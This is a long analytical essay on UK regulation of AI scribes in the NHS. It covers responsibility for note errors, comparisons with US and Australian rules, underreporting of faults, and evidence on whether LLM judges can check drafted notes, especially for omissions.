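The change probably saved makers of ordinary scribes less time than the argument about delay implies. Makers can certify their own Class I devices, the lowest class, and need an outside body to certify a product only if it is Class IIa or higher. Under the rules that the MHRA considers most relevant to scribes, software reaches Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis. Claiming that the software supports a clinician's diagnostic work can also be enough, so the slogan in Example 7 might put an ordinary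 summariser in Class IIa. Other scribes that count as devices would normally be Class I. The longest delays therefore affect products that make or support diagnoses, and the July guidance left those under device law.

Makers of ordinary scribes also avoid some duties that continue after sale. According to NHS England's revised guidance, a device maker has to monitor its product, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the regulator. This work could reveal a fault that recurs across many hospitals, which a clinician checking one note at a time would struggle to notice. Where makers don't have these duties, hospitals depend more on their own monitoring and their contracts with suppliers.

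### What clinicians and hospital boards still have to do

On the day the guidance appeared, NHS England and the MHRA sent a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), to the chief executives and information officers of NHS trusts and of the boards that plan local services. The two bodies said that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving anything the software generates before anyone relies on it for patient care, and that users must keep applying their professional judgement to transcripts and summaries.

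Under the letter, boards should also train staff in the software's limits and in how to report incidents, consider automation bias, and monitor how the tools perform. They should understand what each product is for and establish who is responsible for decisions that draw on its output. The board is therefore responsible for the conditions in which clinicians review the text they answer for. But the letter sets no minimum review time and no target for the share of errors reviewers should catch, so a board could do all of this and still run clinics in which nobody has time to read the drafts properly.

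NHS England requires every supplier of digital health software in England to complete a clinical safety case under the standard DCB0129, whether or not the product is legally a medical device. The organisation that uses the product must do the same for its own setting under a companion standard, DCB0160, and keep a hazard log. It should also audit its notes regularly.

This can be a lot of work for a small GP practice. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in south-east England, advised its members in 2025 that each deployment needed a clinical safety officer with special training, and that it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own. It wanted regional health bodies to fund a GP who could do the job for several practices. Leaving the clinician to answer for the note means little work for the regulator, but somebody at the practice still has to do the safety work.

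The technology industry welcomed the July guidance. In an August statement, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade association techUK argued that most scribes on the market are administrative tools and that treating them as devices had always been "a cautionary, interim position". It stressed that clinicians remain responsible for checking the output and that diagnostic products remain under device law. It also noted that trusts can still require device status when they buy a scribe, so a cautious hospital can keep applying the 2025 rule.

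The 2025 rule asked for AI scribes to have at least Class I status, which makers could certify themselves, whereas software that allows direct diagnosis needs outside certification. techUK's criticism of any framework that "imposes identical requirements on an AI scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm" therefore does not apply to the rule. A better argument for the change is that device status did little to improve the drafts, and that the checks hospitals need most are local. The statement gives no error figures that would show whether this is true.

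The rules may soon change again. In October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations for a new framework (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). The July guidance interprets the 2002 regulations, so a new framework could move the boundary.

### The American comparison

The United States also exempts some software used in healthcare, but it does so by excluding certain software functions from the definition of a medical device. Congress made this change in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, quotes four of these exclusions in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019).

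One provision of the statute covers administrative support of a healthcare facility. It lists tasks such as billing, appointment schedules, admissions and stock management. The list does not include writing clinical notes, but it is not exhaustive.

Another covers software that serves as an electronic patient record, to the extent that it transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of the equivalent of a paper chart. Three conditions apply. Health professionals, or people working under their supervision, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of a federally certified system. The maker must not intend the software to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. In its online guide for makers, *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?*, FDA adds that it does not currently intend to enforce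 device rules against software that lacks the certification but meets the other two conditions.

An AI scribe fits this exclusion only roughly. The scribe's maker can argue that a signed note is the modern equivalent of an entry in a paper chart, and that a professional has reviewed it. But a program that selects what to include does more than convert a format. Review also matters less under this wording than in the British examples, because the condition is also met if a professional created, stored or transferred the record. The FDA can bring excluded software back under device law if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

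The clinician's review matters most in the exclusion for decision support, meaning software that helps a professional to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, gives the text of the version issued on 29 January. To escape device law, the software must meet four conditions:

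- It does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

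For the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The guidance notes that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine its reasoning.

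Suppose a tool used in the cough consultation listed three possible causes, with the guideline and patient details behind each. It might fall outside device law in the United States, but in Britain it would look much like Example 6 and would probably be a device. American law is more permissive about clinical suggestions but more explicit about what a reviewer needs to check them. The British guidance on summaries for review contains no such test. A summary is based on the conversation, so a GP who took part has already heard the evidence, but a clinician who worked through an interpreter heard only part of it.

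The American time test would not help every busy clinician either, because it covers only decisions that are urgent for the patient. It would not cover a GP who is running 40 minutes late and seeing a patient with a cough that has lasted two months, though the GP may read the screen just as hastily.

### When a scribe gains new functions

A maker can launch a scribe as a plain summariser, with no device approval, and add more ambitious functions once hospitals depend on it. A clinician who agreed to answer for summaries in January may find in June that the same product suggests treatments. The MHRA notes that the underlying technology lets makers rapidly move to more complex uses than the ones they started with. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA predict that scribes will eventually order medicines and diagnostic tests, and they tell hospitals to buy products that can connect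 to the patient record and so support more advanced functions.

The guidance answers this objection by requiring a fresh assessment whenever the product changes. If an update to the GP's scribe adds a button marked "suggest next steps", the MHRA expects the maker to reconsider whether device law applies. The product would now resemble Example 6, so the maker would have to comply with device law to keep selling it in that form. The GP would still answer for the summary, but would no longer be the only safeguard against a bad suggestion. The joint letter also asks hospital boards to review any change that might alter a product's status, and to secure contractual rights to manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

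This is a good answer in principle because it ties the regulator's involvement to what the product does now. But the maker makes the first assessment, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that nothing important has changed. Australia has tested a similar rule. The TGA, its medicines and devices regulator, does not treat a scribe as a device if it only records, transcribes and translates conversations without adding clinical content. The TGA's *Digital Scribes* form tells suppliers to assess every new feature and to apply for registration before supplying any that makes the product a device.

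The regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their product as one, relying instead on disclaimers (Yesil, 2026, *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*). In August 2026, after a year of discussions with suppliers, the regulator announced that it was moving to enforcement (The Medical Republic, 2026, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*). Twelve products are a small sample, and some of the functions may have been there from the start. Still, the result suggests that requiring makers to reassess their own products will achieve little unless somebody checks that they do.

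Some changes involve no new feature. NHS England warns that a user can, even unintentionally, give a scribe an instruction that takes it beyond its intended purpose. For example, a GP might ask the software to "tidy up the plan" and get back a plan with an extra test. Suppliers on the national registry must build in safeguards against this, but the MHRA does not treat misuse by itself as creating a new intended purpose, so the episode need not lead to a reassessment. The GP did at least give the instruction and can check the reply closely. It is harder to expect the same vigilance when the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight with one slightly more likely to record possibilities as diagnoses. The screen would look the same, and unless the supplier had told the hospital about the update, the GP would have no particular reason to read more carefully.

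## The case that makers and hospitals should share responsibility

When a supplier updates the model that drafts a GP's notes, the GP who signs them answers for the change, even though the practice may not have known about it. People who want makers and hospitals to share responsibility cite cases like this. They agree that the signing clinician should read the note, but they object to relying on that alone when other people build the software, buy it and decide how many patients the clinic sees.

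Supporters of shared responsibility begin with the point that deciding what to leave out of a note takes clinical judgement. Suppose the consultation about the cough runs to 1,500 words and the note to 150. The patient has mentioned in passing that she wakes up sweating and that her skirts have become loose. The software leaves out both remarks and uses the space for ramipril. Every sentence in the note is true, but the next doctor will read about a drug side effect and may not think of ordering an X-ray. Clinicians disagree about which remarks a note can omit, as the GPs in the 2022 Babylon study did.

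The signing clinician sees the result of this selection but not how the software made it. Drafts do not normally list what the software left out, so the GP has to remember the loose skirts or search the transcript, if the product keeps one. Many clinicians also had no say in choosing the product. A hospital doctor uses whatever the trust has bought, although a GP in a small practice may be the buyer too. Editing also takes time. At the 4.5 minutes per draft that clinicians needed in simulations, a GP with 25 patients would spend nearly two hours a day on it.

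The last part of the argument concerns incentives. The clinician can reduce only the miss rate *m*, and only as far as the clinic's timetable allows, while the maker can reduce the draft error rate *p* for every user at once.

Suppose a fault makes the software drop a negative, such as "no" or "not", from one draft in 2,000. A GP who signs 5,000 notes a year would get two or three of these drafts and might think the errors were random. Across 2,000 GPs, it would happen about 5,000 times a year. The maker could look for the fault before release by running thousands of test sentences through the software, and could then fix it for every user. If only the GPs are held responsible for the flawed notes, the maker has less reason to pay for that work.

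Makers of poor products lose customers only if the customers notice the errors. Hospitals mostly measure time saved and how much clinicians edit, and unnoticed errors affect neither. Hospitals have a similar incentive problem. A trust benefits when AI scribes let it fit more patients into a clinic, but the extra appointments may use up the time clinicians need to read the drafts.

### Doctors' objections to the July guidance

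The Royal College of Physicians made this case in July 2026, after the MHRA placed ordinary AI scribes outside medical device law. The college called the tools "inference machines" because they identify, interpret and rank information instead of just writing it down. It warned that products that do similar things in practice might face different rules depending on how their makers market them. It also expected responsibility for inaccurate notes to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts.

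The college is right about marketing, since the MHRA's own examples include two identical products with different legal status. Its warning about weaker oversight of decision support is less convincing, because software that suggests diagnoses or treatments still falls under device law. The college answers that a summary which informs a diagnosis is "decision support in all but name", but by that standard a note typed by a doctor would be too. The AI scribe differs because the software, rather than the doctor, chose what to include.

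The college is not opposed to AI scribes. Anne Kinderlerer, its clinical digital health lead, wants them to work with patient records and help clinicians order the right tests. She fears that failures under light regulation would damage confidence and lead to harsher rules later. The college asked for continued oversight, systems to detect harm and proper evaluation of the benefits. A health service could set up all three without classing the products as devices.

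The BMJ's *AI scribes* reported that the guidance had also dismayed other doctors and patient advocates, who complained that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. A GP is well qualified to judge whether a note of her own consultation is right, but judging whether a product is safe across thousands of consultations requires recordings, a proper sample and somebody with time to compare the notes with the recordings.

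The critics also pointed to "lossy compression", in which the software discards part of the sound to shrink the recording before transcribing it. Music files and phone calls use similar techniques and usually remain intelligible, so compression may cause few errors by itself. But the maker decides how much sound to discard, and a clinician who finds the wrong drug name in a draft can't tell whether the cause was compression, a poor microphone or the language model.

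### The moral crumple zone

The concern that the wrong person can be blamed for a failure predates AI scribes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents in which people and automated systems shared control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had only limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

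Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

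Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The control room's designers had also not given the operators the information they needed. She finds a similar pattern in reactions to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, and extends the idea to self-driving cars.

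An omission in a draft resembles the closed valves, because nothing on the screen shows the GP that the software left out the night sweats. The comparison is much weaker for the invented chest examination, because the GP knows it never happened and can delete the line. She has far more control than the operators had. Elish's concept therefore supports shared responsibility for errors that a clinician could not reasonably have seen, but it does not excuse a clinician who signs without reading.

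### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green concludes that these policies assume, without examination, that people can do this effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. In remarks to the *Financial Times*, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he gave a practical reason that would be familiar to GPs: overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

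Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to prevent it. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because it believes a person will catch the mistakes. If a mistake gets through, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green therefore wants institutions to bear the main burden. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the proposal.

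*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises the same doubt about American policy, in which human review is fast becoming the standard safeguard for AI in government.

Green's evidence does not show that clinicians cannot check notes. Many government algorithms predict something the overseer cannot yet know, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas the GP heard the conversation that the draft summarises. Experiments on clinical review are a better guide to how many errors clinicians catch.

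His test for institutions applies to hospitals more easily. A trust that relied on its own clinicians to review notes would first have to measure how many serious errors they miss under normal working conditions. The July letter from NHS England and the MHRA doesn't require that measurement, so a board can approve a scribe while relying on a safeguard it has never tested.

### Errors that go unreported

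Makers and hospitals can correct a recurring fault only if they hear about it. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several cases Healthwatch collected. One patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the software had dropped the first word.

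In another case, the software replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third summary left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A fourth recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Prozac advice was a hallucination, although The Next Web treats the errors as slips in transcription.

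Both sides can use the lost "null" as evidence. The clinician who signed the letter could have caught the error by comparing the letter with the test result, but a maker can also test for dropped negatives before release.

Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient, a healthcare professional, who found a misdiagnosis in their summary and was told it was a typo. Someone without medical training might have believed the diagnosis, and the error could have stayed in the record.

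Healthwatch received only 44 stories, from people who chose to respond, so the stories can't show how common such errors are. One respondent found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.

Healthwatch also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the healthcare professional clearly committed to checking the accuracy of the text. This supports keeping the clinician's review, but it doesn't mean patients want the clinician to take all the blame. Healthwatch asked for clarity about the roles and liability of makers, health services, professionals and regulators. It also wanted national standards on how staff should check summaries and where patients can take a complaint.

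Among the 2,795 poll respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that anyone had used an AI scribe, though in many cases, perhaps most, nobody had used one. But patients who don't know that software drafted their notes have no reason to report a mistake as a software fault.

Official reports are scarce too. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices, received five about AI scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to the trade journal HSJ (2026). They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files and patients' consent. Suppose that NHS clinicians signed a million AI-drafted notes in that time and that one in 10,000 still contained a serious error. There would then be 100 notes with serious errors, or 20 for every report.

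HSJ also searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 suppliers on NHS England's registry and found only three. The MHRA replied that people could have used a separate form, and then added the other 20. Hugh Harvey, founder of the health technology consultancy Hardian Health, blamed the low numbers partly on the effort of reporting and partly on lack of awareness. Clinicians may think of the scheme even less often now that the MHRA has clarified that an ordinary scribe is not a device.

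Buyers also have trouble checking what makers tell them. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 118 products, nine of which claimed Class I device status, and found only six of those nine on the MHRA's register. Most makers published a data protection statement, but few backed it up with documents such as an impact assessment. Buyers had to contact the maker or book a demonstration to get access to 51 of the products. The review's data collection ended before NHS England published its supplier registry. The registry should make checking easier, although suppliers certify their own entries.

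The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has since opened an inquiry into AI scribes in adult hospital care. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that the inquiry was opened because hospitals are adopting the tools faster than anyone has established their safety, and because national work has concentrated on efficiency. Investigators also saw signs that systems for reporting AI incidents are too immature to be relied on to identify new risks. They will examine how the tools have harmed or could harm patients, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for them locally and nationally. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. Until then, the small number of reports can't show that the tools are safe, and the Healthwatch cases can't show that they are less safe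 than notes written by hand.

### How well the replies succeed

Defenders of the July guidance can reply that every summary is selective, and that doctors who dictate letters and human scribes also leave out most of the conversation. This refutes the claim that selection alone should make a product a medical device, but it is a much weaker objection to shared responsibility. A doctor who dictates chooses what to include, and a doctor with a human scribe can ask why the note doesn't mention the night sweats. A doctor using an AI scribe hasn't made the selection and may get no reliable explanation of it.

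They can also point out that device status does not prevent errors. That is a sound objection to restoring the 2025 rule and doing nothing more, since a self-issued Class I certificate would not have restored the missing word "null". The trade association techUK has also warned against classing too much AI as a medical device. But the monitoring and reporting duties that come with device status directly address the shortage of reports, and a government could impose them on makers of AI scribes without classing the products as devices.

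Hospitals already have safety duties, such as safety cases and hazard logs. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against NHS organisations in England, has also published guidance on indemnity and liability when they use AI. The signing clinician therefore does not carry the whole burden in England. But HSSIB's concerns about reporting suggest that the existing duties have not yet made problems visible.

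If three parties are responsible for the same task, each may leave the checking to the others. That danger is smaller if each has a different task. The GP can be responsible for reading the draft, the trust for giving the GP time to read it, and the maker for testing each new version. A trust that books patients every eight minutes could not then defend itself by pointing out that the GP had signed the note.

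### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare backed shared responsibility in its final report on 10 September 2026. Patient Safety Learning recorded that respondents to the commission's call for evidence had strongly agreed that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution, though healthcare professionals wanted to keep clinical accountability. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the model the commissioners chose, which gives makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties.

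They recommended that contracts between makers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without enough support. They also wanted the government to help providers assess whether they are ready to use a product safely, and to work with health organisations so that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

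Other recommendations deal with errors that go unseen. The commissioners called for improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, more regular reports on how products perform, and fines for makers that break the law. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they also proposed continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and a way for the public to search safety information about them, including adverse incidents.

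In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, welcomed a proposal to give makers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually use a product and where its design leads them into mistakes. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident made a similar recommendation after operators misread their instruments.

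The commissioners were less definite about who should pay when something goes wrong. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, welcomed their recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" and should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that they made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but the gap is real, because new duties for makers do not by themselves give an injured patient, or a doctor who has been sued, a better claim against the maker.

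Many of the proposals also apply only to medical devices, so under the July guidance they would not cover an ordinary AI scribe. The commissioners recommended updating the definition of a device and criticised self-declared Class I status because it leaves regulators with a limited understanding of products' risks and benefits. The government has accepted all the commission's recommendations. The MHRA will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and a full timetable is due by spring that year, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). In the meantime, a trust that wants the maker of an ordinary scribe to monitor errors and warn every customer about known faults will have to write those duties into its contract.

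## The case for letting software do some or all of the checking

A contract can require the tool's maker to monitor errors, but someone still has to find them by comparing the notes with what people said. Clinicians rarely have time to do this thoroughly, so supporters of automated checking would give much of the work to a second program.

The case for letting software do some of the checking starts with the limits of human attention. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in *JAMA* that people's vigilance is an unreliable safeguard, according to PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). BMJ Future Health (2026) raises a similar objection to keeping a "clinician in the loop", which the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend: clinicians who are already short of time with their patients have to oversee the software as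 well.

Software works quickly and applies the same procedure to the last note of the day as to the first. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of language models as evaluators in healthcare, describes an experiment in which a model graded summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's grades were close to the physicians', with a coefficient of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

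### Guiding the reviewer or doing without one

On the moderate view, software shows clinicians where to look, and they still sign every note. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that marks individual sentences of a medical summary as possible hallucinations and uses a separate control for omissions. It relies on a statistical method called conformal risk control. The developer takes a sample of summaries with labelled errors, decides what share of errors may go unflagged, and sets the flagging threshold so that the average share stays within that limit. The guarantee holds only if later summaries resemble the sample. Many earlier methods withheld a whole draft when the software was uncertain, so a clinician could lose a long summary because of one doubtful claim.

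In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) similarly want their software to alert clinicians to possible errors before a text enters the permanent record, because they consider it "impossible for clinician vigilance alone to ensure factuality". They also suggest that software could reject and revise weak drafts before a clinician sees them.

The strong view is that some notes need no human review. Neither group goes that far, but the time review takes is an argument for it. As drafts improve, reviewers spend longer for each serious error they catch, and a hospital might do more good by giving that time to patients. A checking program could send doubtful notes to a clinician and file the rest. Every note it filed without review would count as replacement use, and a tool that also ordered tests based on those notes would be a medical device in Britain.

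The argument is stronger if checked drafts are more accurate than the notes clinicians write. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from acted and simulated consultations and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American notes 7.1. However, language models did the auditing, and the standard was strict, since a good note leaves out much of what people say. By contrast, in a study reported by HealthDay, raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher than those by AI scribes in all five test cases. No second program had corrected the AI drafts in that study, and whether correction would close the gap depends on how many errors such a program can find.

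### Checking what a note contains

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a draft note, a source such as the transcript, and instructions for finding faults. It returns a verdict or a score. In the simplest version, the judge reads the whole note and gives a single answer.

VeriFact uses one model to break both the text and the patient's existing records into short statements. For each statement in the text, the software retrieves the most relevant facts from the records, and the model decides whether they support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it. In one example, a machine-written summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure, so the software marked the statement as unsupported and gave the reason.

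To test this, Chung and colleagues had three clinicians judge each of 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. The work took 1,618 hours in all. On machine-written summaries, the software agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements. The version published in *NEJM AI* reports 93.2%, against 88.5% for the highest agreement between clinicians, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

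The comparison somewhat favors the software. The software was compared with a consensus, which cancels out some individual errors, while the clinicians were compared with one another. The highest figures also come from different tasks. In the 2025 version, the software reached 92.7% on whole sentences, while the clinicians reached 88.5% on short claims, where the software scored 88.8%. Most statements in the machine-written summaries were correct, so much of the agreement concerns easy cases. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Selecting those statements exaggerates the disagreement, but they include the unsupported statements a checker is meant to find.

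An AI scribe's note, unlike a hospital summary, also includes information that is new that day. VeriFact treats the existing record as the truth, so it can't confirm that a patient started coughing two months ago if she first mentioned it today. A checker for scribes has to use the transcript as well. Chung and colleagues also state that VeriFact evaluates only what a text contains, so it can't detect omissions.

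### A benchmark of 500 single-error pairs

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark, published in August 2026, to test whether LLM judges could detect omissions, so they needed notes that certainly lacked a known fact. For each consultation, a language model listed the facts in the transcript with supporting quotations, and further model calls audited the list. Software then corrected the reference note until it matched the list. The researchers copied this "clean" note and removed one fact from the copy.

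Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. In one round of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 71 passed a check by models from two different families. The others failed mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere in the note. The finished set has 298 pairs with a missing fact and 202 with added or altered content. All the consultations were acted, simulated or scripted.

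They then tested eight judge designs, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The instructions told the judge to check that the transcript supported the note, or to check that and also look for anything important that was missing.
- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers ran the judge once, or eight times and combined the answers.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off to match the budgets of routine use. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw. They counted a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

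The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores prove little, but the four that had one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

A hospital has only the note itself, with no error-free version to compare it with. The two yes-or-no designs that told the judge to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged about 32% of the complete ones. Judges did far better with added or altered content. The simplest design flagged 84.0% of notes containing it and 8.9% of clean notes. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the figures were 92.6% and 2.7%.

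Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. On a separate set of clinical texts whose errors physicians had labelled, the best of the eight designs caught 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, although it had no transcript to check against.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues reached a similar result on omissions, using answers from medical chatbots instead of clinical notes. They tested whether judges gave higher scores to answers that clinicians considered complete. With 0.5 again meaning chance, the judges' results ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on one set of answers and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another.

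Fox and colleagues explain why the model judge has trouble finding omissions. It can compare a sentence about an invented examination with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no sentence to compare, and the question "is anything missing?" doesn't indicate where to look.

### Looking for facts one at a time

The fix replaces that open question with many narrow ones. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. In the cough consultation, the list might include the penicillin allergy, the night sweats and the loose skirts. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. The software then checks the note for each remaining fact, and flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

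This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. Among notes with an omission graded critical, it flagged 39.7%. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a GP can go straight to the relevant entry, such as an allergy. Averaging the software's answers over the whole list shows little difference between clean notes and notes with an omission (95.3% and 92.9% of facts present, respectively), because one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes an average.

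An automated search for better instructions produced a separate method, a prompt that tells a single model to list the facts and check them all in one go. It worked only when the researchers let the model reason at length. Using the majority verdict of three calls, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, including 58.9% of those with a critical omission, and 6.2% of the clean notes. Its flag is just a score below 10 out of 10, so the clinician still has to work out what is missing. Each call costs about 5 cents, while the procedure with separate steps costs about 45 cents a note.

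Both methods automate the kind of checklist that Savkov and colleagues had clinicians write by hand. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) suggests that software checks notes well once it has a good list. When clinicians chose the key facts for hospital cases, a jury of language models agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians slightly better than a single expert did (0.81 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). Writing the list is therefore probably a large part of the difficulty.

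Both methods fail to catch an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the full note might record the penicillin allergy under "Allergies" and again in the plan, as a reason to avoid amoxicillin. If the software drops only the first entry, the checker finds the allergy in the plan and passes the note. The step-by-step procedure flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, no better than its false-alarm rate. These omissions lose the least information, since a careful reader of the whole note would find the fact, but a prescriber who looks only under "Allergies" would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

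The rates also changed when the researchers tried the methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, taken from their companion audit, *One note in three*. The step-by-step procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which the audit had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these groups. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit had missed or judged too minor. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, while the best ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%. On real notes, the repair therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

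All four researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output, and they designed the step-by-step procedure themselves. The physician who checked samples of the results was the lead author. The researchers have published the note pairs, prompts and benchmark judgements, so others can test the methods, but they have not published the text of the commercial notes.

Better models may catch more omissions. Asked once to look for errors and omissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers counted anything short of a perfect score from Gemini as a flag, it caught 44.9% of the notes with an omission, more than either repair caught with GPT-5.4, and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, and part of the gain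 may come from extra reasoning, because Gemini could not run with its reasoning fully off. Even so, simply asking a model to check a note may work better than the main results imply. More reasoning did not help with the repeated facts, however, and Gemini's ordinary judgements were also no better than chance on them. Developers have released newer models since the test, so a hospital choosing a checker should rerun the benchmark with the model it intends to use.

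### Which tasks software can take over

The evidence best supports having software make the first comparison of each statement in the draft with the transcript. It can do this for every note and mark or correct unsupported statements before the clinician starts reading. It would have a good chance of catching advice to quit smoking that nobody gave, or a firm diagnosis where the clinician said only "possibly due to the ramipril". It could not catch a drug name that the speech recognition had misheard, because the transcript would contain the same mistake. It also could not determine whether the GP had listened to the patient's chest if nobody mentioned it aloud.

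Software can also look for specific facts that a note should contain, such as allergies and changes of medicine. A flag for a missing allergy is useful because the GP can check it in seconds, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes lack such a fact. At the benchmark rates, the step-by-step procedure would flag about 12 of those 50, along with 26 complete notes. A clinic that reviewed only the flagged notes would file the other 38 flawed ones unread. With the single prompt, it would file about 32 flawed notes unread and have 59 false alarms.

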